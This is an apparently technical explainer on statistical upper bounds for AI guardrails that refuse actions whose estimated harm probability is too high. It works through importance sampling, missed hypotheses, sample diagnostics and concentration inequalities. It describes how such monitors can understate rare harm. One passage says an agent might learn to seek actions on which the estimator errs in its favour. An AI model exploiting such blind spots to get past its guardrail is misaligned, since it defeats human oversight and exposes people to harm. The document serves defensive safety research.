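# High-confidence upper bounds on harm probability for act-or-refuse decisions

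## The decision and the estimate behind it

In AI safety, a guardrail is a system that checks each action or answer an AI proposes during use and allows or refuses it. Developers also test models before release, but they can't test a system in every context it will meet. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from this limitation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They propose estimating the probability of harm for each candidate action as it comes up, and refusing the action if that probability is too high.

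The guardrail has only an estimate of that probability. It can sample a limited number of possible accounts of the world, work out how likely harm is under each, and average the results, but a different sample would have given a different average. If the estimate is 0.4% and the limit is 1%, the true probability may still be above the limit. An upper confidence bound accounts for this error. It is a number, computed from the same samples, that is at or above the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Methods for computing the bound differ in what they assume and in how many safe actions they lead a guardrail to refuse.

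### Hypotheses and the average harm probability

A hypothesis, written τ, is one candidate account of how the world works. It gives any proposed action a harm probability h(τ) between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) proposes to delete some old database records. Under one hypothesis the records are duplicates and deleting them is harmless, while under another they are the only copy and deleting them will probably destroy something people need.

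The evidence seldom settles which hypothesis is true. The posterior, written π, is the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior (the hypothesis's probability before the evidence) times the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that favours short hypotheses, so that ten extra bits in a hypothesis's description divide its prior probability by 1,024.

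The average harm probability μ is the mean of h over the posterior:

μ = Σ π(τ) h(τ), summed over all hypotheses τ.

This average is usually called the posterior predictive probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues defend it on safety grounds. If two explanations fit the data equally well but only one predicts harm, ordinary training methods may produce a model that relies entirely on either one, making its forecast unjustifiably confident. The average gives weight to both explanations. However, a correct hypothesis may have little effect on the average if the others disagree with it, so some designs use the worst plausible hypothesis instead.

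The harm threshold C is the highest harm probability at which the guardrail lets an action through. People have to choose C according to how bad the harm would be. If μ were known, the guardrail would allow the action when μ is at most C and refuse it otherwise.

In the example used in the following sections, the threshold C is 0.01. Harmless hypotheses, under which the deletion does no damage, hold 0.995 of the posterior. Dangerous ones hold the remaining 0.005, and each gives a harm probability of 0.8. The average harm probability is therefore 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004. That is below the threshold, so a guardrail with access to μ would allow the deletion.

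### Drawing dangerous hypotheses too often

With two kinds of hypothesis, the sum fits on one line. A realistic guardrail involves far more hypotheses than any computer can list, so it has to sample them. The obvious way is to draw hypotheses from the posterior and average their harm probabilities.

This works badly for rare dangers. In the example, one draw in 200 is dangerous on average, so 100 draws contain no dangerous hypothesis about 61% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly zero. It takes 598 draws to have a 95% chance of including even one. In general, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes, the number of draws needed to see a rare event once grows as one over its probability. A usefully precise estimate takes even more draws. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calculates that reducing the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error)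 to a tenth of the true value takes about 100/ε draws for an event of probability ε. That is about 20,000 draws for the example, and about 10¹¹ for an event with a probability of one in a billion, which is nearer to what one would want for a catastrophe.

Importance sampling is the standard remedy. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes it as using what is known about the rare event to draw more often from the region that matters, then correcting for the oversampling. Here the skewed sampler is a distribution q that draws dangerous hypotheses more often than the posterior does. Each draw gets an importance weight w(τ) = π(τ)/q(τ), which is below 1 for hypotheses that q oversamples and above 1 for those it undersamples. The guardrail estimates μ by averaging the weighted harm, w(τ)h(τ), over all its draws.

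The correction works because q cancels. The mean of weighted harm under the sampler is

Σ q(τ) · [π(τ)/q(τ)] · h(τ)

= Σ π(τ) h(τ) = μ.

The sum in the first line runs only over hypotheses that the sampler can draw, those with q(τ) above zero. It equals μ if these include every hypothesis with both some posterior probability and some probability of harm, which is the coverage condition. Harmless hypotheses can be left out because they add nothing to μ. If a dangerous one is left out, the mean falls short of μ by exactly that hypothesis's π(τ)h(τ), and more draws do not correct this.

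The condition is stricter when the guardrail cannot compute the weights exactly. Often it can compute the prior times the likelihood for a given hypothesis but not the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. The usual solution is to divide the sum of weighted harm by the sum of the weights, which cancels the unknown constant. Owen points out that the sampler must then cover every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability, including harmless ones. In the example, a sampler that drew only dangerous hypotheses would give each draw a weight of 0.005 and a weighted harm of 0.004, which is exactly right. Dividing by the sum of the weights would instead give 0.8, which is 200 times too high.

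That extreme sampler is also, in theory, the best one. Owen shows that the estimate has no sampling error if q is proportional to π(τ)h(τ), because every draw then returns μ. This q is the posterior over hypotheses given that harm occurs. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests drawing approximately from that distribution, much as a person thinks of a plausible disaster before acting. But the weight of each draw is μ/h(τ), so computing it requires μ, the quantity being estimated, and a usable sampler can only move partway toward this distribution.

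Owen's project-planning example shows how much a well-chosen skew in the sampling can reduce the variance of an estimate. A software project of ten tasks takes 15 days if everything goes to plan. Owen makes the durations random and estimates the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. In ordinary simulation this happened twice in 10,000 runs. Owen then quadrupled the average durations of the four tasks that determine the finishing date, and weighted the results to correct for the change. With 200,000 draws the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1% of that, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than without the skew. An earlier attempt had stretched all ten tasks by the same factor. One draw then carried 43% of the total weight, and the 10,000 draws were equivalent to about five equally weighted ones.

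### The example in numbers

The sampler in the running example draws dangerous hypotheses 10% of the time, which is twenty times their total posterior probability. Within each group, it draws hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability, so all members of a group have the same weight.

| | Harmless hypotheses | Dangerous hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability, π | 0.995 | 0.005 |
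| Harm probability, h | 0 | 0.8 |
| Share of draws, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Importance weight, w = π/q | about 1.106 | 0.05 |
| Weighted harm, w·h | 0 | 0.04 |

Weighted harm is 0.04 in a tenth of draws and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.004, the correct value. Reaching a standard error of a tenth of μ now takes 900 draws instead of 20,000.

The estimate still varies between samples. With only ten draws, it can be 0, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and so on, depending on how many of the drawn hypotheses are dangerous. It is exactly zero about 35% of the time. About 7% of the time, three or more of the ten are dangerous and the estimate exceeds the threshold of 0.01. A guardrail that compared it directly with the threshold would then refuse a safe action.

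The opposite mistake is worse. If the dangerous hypotheses hold 0.015 of the posterior and everything else stays the same, μ is 0.012 and the guardrail should refuse. Each dangerous draw has a weighted harm of 0.12, so one among the ten is enough to put the estimate over the threshold. But 35% of the time none of the ten draws is dangerous, so the estimate is zero and the deletion goes ahead.

The error rate δ limits the probability of this second mistake. It is the allowed probability that the upper bound falls below the true value μ, and in the example it is 0.05. Suppose the guardrail allows an action only when its upper confidence bound is at most C. If μ is above C, the action can pass only when the bound falls below μ, which happens with probability at most δ. The deletion with μ = 0.012 would therefore pass at most 5% of the time, compared with 35% when the guardrail uses the estimate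 alone.

The probability here is over the random draws, with the action and the evidence held fixed. A δ of 0.05 therefore does not mean that 5% of the actions let through cause harm. That share depends on which actions the AI proposes and on what happens afterward.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The guardrail's number mixes three kinds of uncertainty, and an upper confidence bound of the sort just described deals with only one of them.

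Even if a hypothesis is true, the outcome can still be uncertain. In the example, if the records are the only copy, deleting them still has a one in five chance of doing no harm, perhaps because nobody ever needs them again. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that a predictor that commits to a single hypothesis can express only this kind of uncertainty.

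Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which hypothesis is true, and the posterior expresses it. Evidence can reduce it. For example, finding a backup might lower the total posterior probability of the dangerous hypotheses from 0.005 to almost zero. Searching for a backup and not finding one would raise both that probability and μ.

μ already includes both of these. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about posterior predictions in general, where randomness in outcomes enters through each hypothesis and doubt about the hypotheses enters through the averaging. The two can't be separated after averaging. If we were certain of a single hypothesis with a harm probability of 0.004, μ would be the same as in the example, but looking for a backup would be pointless.

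Sampling error arises because the guardrail estimates μ from a sample of the hypotheses rather than all of them. μ is fixed given the evidence, the prior and the action, so drawing more hypotheses reduces the error without changing μ. An upper confidence bound accounts only for this error. If the prior is badly chosen or the evidence is misleading, μ is a poor guide to the real danger, and so is a valid bound on μ.

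### The Scientist AI proposal

The plans for a "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025 raise the question of what to do about an uncertain harm estimate. This AI would explain data and answer questions with probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI systems, including agents that nobody fully trusts.

The guardrail works in three steps. A generator of theories first produces a range of plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous. A neural network then estimates the probability that the proposed output violates at least one of them. If this estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the output, and a simpler and more limited AI might take over the task. Estimating the probability of at least one violation is more cautious than averaging over interpretations. Elsewhere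 the paper uses the average, the expected probability of harm across interpretations (μ), and it does not quite settle between the two. The paper also calls for the guardrail to reject any query whose premise is close to impossible, because a conditional probability is a ratio and becomes unstable when its denominator is near zero.

The estimate comes from a network with finite training, and the paper divides the resulting errors into two groups. The network may miss a good theory, which needs separate treatment, or it may find roughly the right theories but get the details and probabilities slightly wrong. For errors of detail, Bengio and colleagues suggest putting a confidence interval around the predicted harm probability and using a more conservative guardrail threshold if the interval shows that the estimate is uncertain. They call this doubt "computational uncertainty" because more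 computation reduces it without new data.

The term has a more technical precedent in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022), which studies a standard method for fitting an unknown function with error bars. Exact calculation takes too much computation on large datasets, so people use approximations and treat the approximate posterior as if it were exact. Wenger and colleagues add a separate term for the calculation left undone. It shrinks with every step of computation and reaches zero when the calculation is complete, and they prove that the two terms together give a worst-case bound on the error. They can write the term down because everything in their setting reduces to linear algebra, which is not true of a neural network that estimates harm.

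Computational uncertainty in the Scientist AI sense also includes errors in the network's own figures for π(τ) and h(τ), not just sampling error. If those figures are wrong, drawing more hypotheses from the network only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The running example excludes these errors by assuming that the weights are exact.

The 2025 paper does not give a formula for the more conservative threshold. Lowering the threshold from C to C − m is the same as adding a margin m to the estimate and keeping C, but no fixed m suits every sample size. In the example, the standard error is about 0.0038 with ten draws, nearly as large as μ, and 0.00012 with ten thousand. A margin wide enough for ten draws would lead to needless refusals of safe actions with ten thousand.

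Bengio's earlier essay on a cautious Scientist AI proposes a confidence interval from random draws and "an appropriately conservative decision", without further detail. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's summary of the 2024 work, lists two open questions that are in tension: how to correct conservatively for the estimator's errors, and how to avoid massively overestimating harm. An agent might also learn to look for actions on which the estimator errs in the agent's favour, and a margin based on typical errors would then be too small. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still requires a threshold "chosen conservatively to account for estimation error", and leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

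## Why a weighted estimate can understate rare harm

The guardrail's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals μ. But the guardrail has only one sample, and an unbiased estimate can be too low in most samples. This happens when much of μ comes from hypotheses that the sampler rarely draws. Most samples contain none of these hypotheses and give an estimate below μ, while a few contain one and give an estimate far above it. With a typical sample, the guardrail therefore underestimates μ and may allow an action that it should refuse.

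Drawing directly from the posterior already produces a mild version of this problem. In the running example, most samples of 100 draws give an estimate of zero, and the rest give 0.008 or more, at least twice the true value. But each of these draws has a weight of 1, so a single draw can raise the average of n draws by at most 1/n. With importance weights, a hypothesis of weight 200 can raise it by as much as 200/n. A sampler built to oversample dangerous hypotheses should avoid giving them such large weights, but only for the kinds of danger it has learned to find.

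### A missed hypothesis

Suppose one hypothesis is that a billing system still reads the old database records every night and would certainly fail without them. This hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.02, which is taken from the probability of the harmless hypotheses. The sampler has barely learned this hypothesis and draws it with probability 0.0001.

| | Harmless hypotheses | Dangerous hypotheses the sampler favours | Missed hypothesis |
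|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability, π | 0.975 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Harm probability, h | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Share of draws, q | 0.8999 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Importance weight, w | about 1.083 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Weighted harm, w·h | 0 | 0.04 | 200 |

The average harm probability is now 0.004 + 0.02 = 0.024, more than twice the threshold, so the guardrail should refuse. The sampler can draw every dangerous hypothesis, so the coverage condition holds and the estimate is still unbiased.

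The probability that n draws all miss an event of probability q is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1,000 draws, the chance of never drawing the missed hypothesis is about 90%. The estimate is then about 0.004, the same as if the billing system did not exist, and the deletion goes ahead. In about 9% of samples, the missed hypothesis is drawn once and adds 200/1,000, raising the estimate to about 0.204, more than eight times too high. Practically no sample of this size gives an estimate near the correct value, 0.024.

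Skewness, the usual measure of such lopsidedness, is zero for a symmetric distribution. With 1,000 draws, the skewness of the estimate is about 0.08 in the original example and 3.2 with the missed hypothesis. Quadrupling the number of draws only halves the skewness.

The skewed sampler is now worse than sampling from the posterior itself. A thousand draws from the posterior would include the missed hypothesis about 20 times. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of μ takes about 3,900 draws from the posterior and 694,000 from the skewed sampler. In the original example, it took 20,000 draws from the posterior and 900 from the skewed sampler. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, that if a sampler gives an event a negligible probability compared with its true one, there are sample sizes at which ordinary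 sampling estimates the event's probability accurately and importance sampling does not.

### Accuracy measured from the same draws

A careful designer would also check the estimate's accuracy, usually by estimating its standard error from the spread of weighted harm in the sample. In a sample without the missed hypothesis, weighted harm is 0.04 in about a tenth of draws and 0 in the rest, so the estimated standard error is about 0.0004 and the estimate appears to be some 16 standard errors below the threshold. The true standard error is 0.063, more than 160 times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the missed hypothesis.

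In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that this weakness is general. For any tolerance, there is a single sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however hard the problem. Some problems need more draws than that, so a small estimated variance doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem establishes a principle more than it describes practice, but the billing example shows the same failure at 1,000 draws.

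Another common check uses only the weights. The second moment of the weights, written d₂, is their average square under the sampler:

d₂ = Σ q(τ) w(τ)² = Σ π(τ) w(τ).

The quantity d₂, also called the exponentiated Rényi divergence of order 2, measures how far the posterior is from the sampler. It equals 1 if the two are identical and has no upper limit. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* that the variance of the weights is d₂ − 1, and that the variance of the estimate is at most d₂/n when the quantity being averaged lies between 0 and 1. The effective sample size is n/d₂, roughly the number of posterior draws that would be as informative as the n weighted draws.

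In the original example, d₂ is 1.10, so 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of 909. With the missed hypothesis, d₂ is 5.06 and the effective sample size falls to 198. That one hypothesis contributes 4 of the 5.06. The guardrail cannot compute d₂ without summing over all hypotheses, so in practice people estimate the effective sample size from the draws, as (Σw)²/Σw². In a typical sample without the missed hypothesis, this estimate is still about 909.

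| With 1,000 draws | Original example | Missed hypothesis, typical sample | Missed hypothesis, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm probability | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Standard error | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.063 |
| Effective sample size | 909 | 909 | 198 |
| Average weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Such errors also occur in smooth, one-dimensional problems. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) compares the true and estimated values for a bell-shaped target and a sampler centred in the wrong place. The estimate was too high in every case, and the gap grew as the sampler moved further from the target.

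Even the true effective sample size is of limited use here, because it does not account for harm. A value of 198 would not alarm most users. In the original example, skewing the sampler greatly improved the estimate of harm, but the effective sample size of 909 makes it look as if the skew wasted 9% of the draws. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews a guarantee that importance sampling is accurate for any bounded quantity if n is much larger than d₂. With 1,000 draws and a d₂ of 5, this condition is met, but "accurate" means an error of around √(d₂/n), or 0.07. That error is tolerable when estimating a probability near one half, but it makes the estimate useless when μ is 0.024 and the threshold is 0.01. Upper confidence bounds built on the true d₂ allow for this error, but they need a wide margin to do so.

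### How many draws are needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a sharper answer than the variance does. Their result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the mean of log w when hypotheses come from the posterior. They show that about e^D draws are both necessary and sufficient, provided that log w usually stays close to its mean. More exactly, with n = e^(D+t) draws, the expected absolute error of the estimate is at most

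√(mean of h² over the posterior) × [e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > D + t/2)],

where the probability P is over hypotheses from the posterior. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of draws grows. The second is small if few hypotheses have a weight far above the typical one. With e^(D−t) draws, on the other hand, even the average weight, whose true mean is 1, is likely to fall clearly short of 1.

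Applied directly to the missed-hypothesis example, the formula gives an e^D of about 1.2, which is no guide to estimating μ because the formula again concerns absolute error. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis instead require the ratio of the estimate to the true value to be close to 1, and they replace the posterior with the posterior given that the event occurs. The same argument works for harm probabilities, with w(τ)h(τ)/μ in place of the weight. The required number of draws is then about 10 in the original example and 2,000 with the missed hypothesis.

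Two thousand draws are still too few, since they miss the billing hypothesis 82% of the time. The proviso about log w fails here because, among hypotheses drawn from the posterior given harm, the ratio w·h/μ is about 1.7 one time in six and 8,333 the other five times, so its logarithm is never near its mean. Beh and colleagues replace the proviso with an exact condition for sequences of problems in which the event may become ever rarer. The ratio of the estimate to the true value tends to 1 if and only if w·h/μ divided by n, with hypotheses drawn from that same posterior, tends to zero in probability. In the example, n must therefore be well above 8,333. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including the billing hypothesis at least once.

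All these figures depend on knowing π at hypotheses the sampler has not drawn. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that people use importance sampling because they do not understand the target distribution well, so they can hardly calculate its divergence from the sampler. They propose a check that uses only the draws. It computes the largest single weight's share of the total weight and averages that share over repeated samples. In a typical sample from the billing example the share is 0.1%, well under their suggested limit of 1%. The average over many repetitions is about 1.7%, which exceeds the limit, but only because some repetitions draw the hypothesis that the typical sample misses.

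### The clue in the average weight

The average weight in the sample does differ from that in the original example. The mean of w under the sampler is 1, because q cancels and the posterior sums to 1. In samples without the missed hypothesis, the average weight is about 0.98, and the missing 0.02 is that hypothesis's posterior probability.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that when a sampler never draws some part of the target, the expected average weight equals the share of the target that the sampler covers. One minus the average weight therefore estimates the missing share, which a later bound counts as harm.

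An average weight of 0.98 is a weak warning sign at this sample size. The standard error is about 0.01, so the average is only about two standard errors low. A sampler that is working properly produces an average that low in roughly one sample in 45, so a guardrail that checks thousands of actions would raise many false alarms. Smaller omissions are even harder to notice. Missing a hypothesis under which harm is certain, with a posterior probability just over 0.006, is enough to push μ above the threshold, but it lowers the average weight by only 0.6 standard errors. A shortfall of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 11,000 draws.

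The clue also depends on knowing the weights exactly. If the guardrail has them only up to a constant factor, it cannot distinguish an average of 0.98 from an average of 1. Dividing by their sum makes the average 1 by construction, which in the example changes the estimate from 0.004 to about 0.0041 and removes the evidence of a missing hypothesis.

### The Pareto tail diagnostic

Another approach is to infer unseen large weights from the largest ones in the sample. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights. With 1,000 draws, they use the top 94. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, describes how slowly the tail thins out. When the shape k is positive, only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite if k is above one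 half.

Vehtari and colleagues advise against trusting the estimate if k̂ exceeds 0.7 or 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), whichever is smaller. With n = 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.67. They also give a rough minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k̂)), which is 100 draws at k̂ = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. At k̂ = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times in well-behaved problems.

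The k̂ diagnostic can detect unreliable estimates even when theory guarantees that the weights have finite variance. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues used 10,000 draws to estimate averages under a bell-shaped distribution, and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The weights always had a finite maximum, and therefore finite variance. But the maximum reached about 2 × 10⁷⁷ in 1,024 dimensions, and no observed weight came near it. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had any practical weight, and k̂ correctly indicated that the estimates were unreliable.

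The method also replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. Using it in a guardrail requires care, because reducing the weight of a dangerous hypothesis lowers the harm estimate.

The test succeeds because large weights increase gradually, so the largest observed weights help predict the unobserved ones. The billing hypothesis, however, has a weight of 200, with no intermediate weights leading up to it. In a sample that misses it, the 94 largest weights are all 1.083, which gives no sign that such a large weight exists. Fitting the tail of weighted harm doesn't help either, because every nonzero value is 0.04.

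*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) describes the same limitation. Its example is a posterior with 80% of its probability around one value and 20% around a distant second value. An approximation that covers only one of the two gives nearly constant weights and a k of 0, the value for a thin tail. Vehtari and colleagues later acknowledge that someone could construct a case where the tail only looks thin, but they call such a case artificial and report meeting one in their applications only with very small samples.

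Neural samplers do produce such cases. Xu trained networks to sample from a target with eight separate peaks. Networks that found only two peaks had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the number of draws, but missed 78% to 87% of the target's probability. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, studied networks that learn to sample objects in proportion to a score. Their simplest test was a chain of 100 steps with equally high scores at the two ends and low scores between. A network trained on its own samples quickly learned to stop at the near end, and discovered the far end only after about 190,000 attempts. A sampler of hypotheses trained this way could likewise settle on the first dangers it finds.

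### Evidence from outside the draws

A better statistic computed from the same draws would not solve the problem. Two posteriors can agree, up to the unknown constant, on every hypothesis in the sample and differ only on one that the sampler did not draw. Any calculation on the draws then gives the same answer for both, although μ might be 0.004 under one and close to 1 under the other. Xu proves a stronger version, in which the algorithm may choose where to evaluate the target as it goes along. After any finite number of finite-precision evaluations, there are still two targets that it can't distinguish and whose missing shares differ by almost 100%.

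This argument doesn't apply to the average weight, because the average weight also uses the fact that the posterior sums to 1. Samples from the posterior itself would also help. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) recommends measuring the effective sample size on draws from the target where possible, since that exposes regions the sampler misses. In the billing example, 149 posterior draws would have a 95% chance of including the missed hypothesis, but there would be less need for a skewed sampler if the guardrail could easily draw from the posterior.

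Xu's remedy is to search separately for peaks from many starting points and then check whether the sampler visits each one. In most of the tests, this accurately estimated the share of probability the sampler missed, using a few percent of the compute needed to train the sampler. But with R starting points, the method can entirely miss a peak that a single search reaches less than one time in R, even if that peak holds a lot of probability.

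## Upper bounds from concentration inequalities

A concentration inequality limits how often an average of random draws lands far from its true mean. The guardrail's estimate is such an average, so adding a margin that depends on the number of draws n and the error rate δ turns it into an upper confidence bound. The guarantee holds for any number of draws, even ten, and for every distribution that meets the inequality's assumptions.

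Most of the inequalities below assume that the draws are independent, that the weights are exact, and that weighted harm lies between 0 and a known ceiling b. In the running example b is 0.04, the weighted harm of a dangerous hypothesis. Textbooks usually state the formulas for quantities between 0 and 1, so one divides weighted harm by b, applies the formula, and multiplies the result by b. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) rescales weighted observations this way when testing causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks.

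The figures below are for a typical sample, in which exactly a tenth of the draws are dangerous and the estimate equals the true value, 0.004. As before, δ is 0.05 and C is 0.01.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The best-known concentration inequality comes from a 1963 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ estimate + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin depends only on b, n and δ, so the guardrail can calculate it before drawing anything. With 100 draws, the margin is 0.0049 and the bound is 0.0089, so the guardrail allows the deletion. With 1,000 draws, the margin falls to 0.0015.

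The proof uses a method that the betting bounds later refine. Let X be a draw of weighted harm divided by b, and let m be its true mean. Hoeffding showed that for any number λ, the quantity exp(λ(m − X) − λ²/8) has a mean of at most 1. The product of these quantities over n independent draws therefore also has a mean of at most 1. The product is nonnegative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. When it is below 1/δ, taking logarithms shows that m exceeds the sample average by less than ln(1/δ)/(nλ) + λ/8. Choosing λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n) minimizes this margin and gives the formula.

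The margin is proportional to the ceiling b, so the number of draws needed for a given margin is proportional to b². Skewing the sampler to lower b can therefore greatly reduce the number of draws. Draws from the posterior have a weight of 1, so their ceiling is 1, and a margin of 0.006 takes about 41,600 of them. The skewed sampler has a ceiling of 0.04 and needs 67 draws for the same margin.

### Bernstein and empirical Bernstein

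Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution between 0 and b, which is half zeros and half draws at the ceiling. Weighted harm in the example is zero nine times out of ten, so it varies much less. Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this if the variance V of weighted harm is known. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive a convenient form from a closely related inequality by Bennett:

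μ ≤ estimate + √( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ) + b ln(1/δ) / (3n).

The ceiling now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. In the example, V is 0.000144, and the margin is 0.0033 with 100 draws and 0.00097 with 1,000.

Bernstein's inequality also gives a more realistic measure of how much skewing helps. For a margin of 0.006, it requires about 830 draws from the posterior but 36 from the skewed sampler. The ratio is about 23, close to the 22 found earlier when the goal was a standard error of a tenth of μ. Hoeffding's inequality gave a ratio of 625. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for harm in the posterior draws being as likely as heads in a coin toss, when harm is actually rare.

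A guardrail does not know V, so Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance Vₙ, the usual estimate with n − 1 in the denominator. Their empirical Bernstein bound is

μ ≤ estimate + √( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The substitution loosens the bound in two ways. The sample variance may be too low, so half of the error rate is reserved for that possibility, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). The proof also adds a margin to the estimated standard deviation, which enlarges the final term about sevenfold. Audibert and colleagues had already published a bound of the same kind with slightly worse constants.

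With 100 draws, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.0068, and just over half of it comes from the final term. The upper bound is 0.0108, so the guardrail refuses the deletion that it would have allowed using Hoeffding's inequality. The empirical Bernstein margin becomes smaller than Hoeffding's at around 450 draws. With 1,000 draws, it is 0.0014 and Hoeffding's is 0.0015.

### Cantelli's inequality and the d₂ bound

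These formulas are of no use if weighted harm has no ceiling. Metelli and colleagues give a simple case in which both distributions are bell-shaped and the target is wider than the sampler. The weights then grow without limit in the tails. Metelli and colleagues start instead from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, which requires only a finite variance. If s is the true standard error of the estimate, the estimate falls short of μ by t or more with probability at most s²/(s² + t²). Setting this equal to δ gives

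μ ≤ estimate + s √( (1 − δ)/δ ).

At δ = 0.05, Cantelli's margin is 4.36 standard errors. In the example, that is 0.0052 with 100 draws and 0.0017 with 1,000, both only slightly larger than Hoeffding's. The gap widens as δ shrinks. If people want an error rate of 0.001 because the harm would be severe, Hoeffding's margin grows by about half, but Cantelli's grows more than sevenfold, to 31.6 standard errors.

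The true standard error is unknown, so Metelli and colleagues replace it with an upper limit based on d₂, the average squared weight. Their theorem is a lower bound on an average, but applying it to −h turns it into an upper bound on harm. If harm probabilities can be as high as 1, it becomes

μ ≤ estimate + √( (1 − δ) d₂ / (δn) ).

In the example, d₂ is 1.10, and the margin is about 0.46 with 100 draws and 0.14 with 1,000. Reducing the margin to 0.006 would take about 580,000 draws, far more than Hoeffding's inequality needs even with ordinary posterior draws.

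The loss comes from replacing each squared weighted harm, w²h², with w², as if every hypothesis could be fully harmful. Almost all of d₂ then comes from harmless hypotheses, and the small weights of the dangerous hypotheses do not reduce the margin.

The d₂ bound, however, works in the billing-system example. With 1,000 draws and a d₂ of 5.06, the margin is 0.31, so the guardrail correctly refuses even when its sample misses the billing hypothesis. But computing this margin requires the true d₂, which the guardrail does not have.

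### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different approach. To test whether μ could equal some value m, they imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true value is lower. Each draw multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(m − weighted harm),

where λ is the size of the bet. Low draws make money and high draws lose it. The largest allowed λ is 1/(b − m), at which a draw at the ceiling would take everything, so wealth can never become negative.

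If μ equals m, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy can make wealth grow on average. If μ is higher than m, the gambler loses on average. So by Markov's inequality, wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ if μ is at least m. When wealth reaches 1/δ (20 at δ = 0.05), the guardrail can rule out m.

Suppose the value being tested is the threshold, 0.01, and the gambler sets λ to 20. A harmless draw then multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a dangerous one multiplies it by 0.4. If μ were 0.01, a quarter of draws would be dangerous and the average multiplier would be 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. In the running example, only a tenth are dangerous. After 100 draws, ten of them dangerous, the gambler has 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.4¹⁰, or about 1,400 units. The guardrail allows the deletion because this is far above the required 20.

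The guarantee holds even when weighted harm can take more than two values, because the multiplier is linear in weighted harm and so its average depends only on the mean of weighted harm. A badly chosen λ makes wealth grow more slowly, which may cause a needless refusal, but it does not raise the error rate.

To get an upper confidence bound, the gambler plays a separate game for every possible value of m. The bound is the smallest value above which every m has been ruled out. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the bets change as draws come in, as long as each bet depends only on earlier draws. For a fixed number of draws, they recommend betting more when the variance observed so far is small. They also cap the bets at a half or three quarters of the maximum, so that one bad draw cannot ruin the gambler.

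The proof of Hoeffding's inequality also multiplies one factor per draw, but those factors usually average less than 1, as in a bet at unfavourable odds. The betting game is exactly fair when m is correct. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every fair game for testing the mean of bounded data has this form, with some choice of bets. Ville's inequality, a stronger result, shows that the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is also at most δ, so a guardrail using these bets may check the result after every draw.

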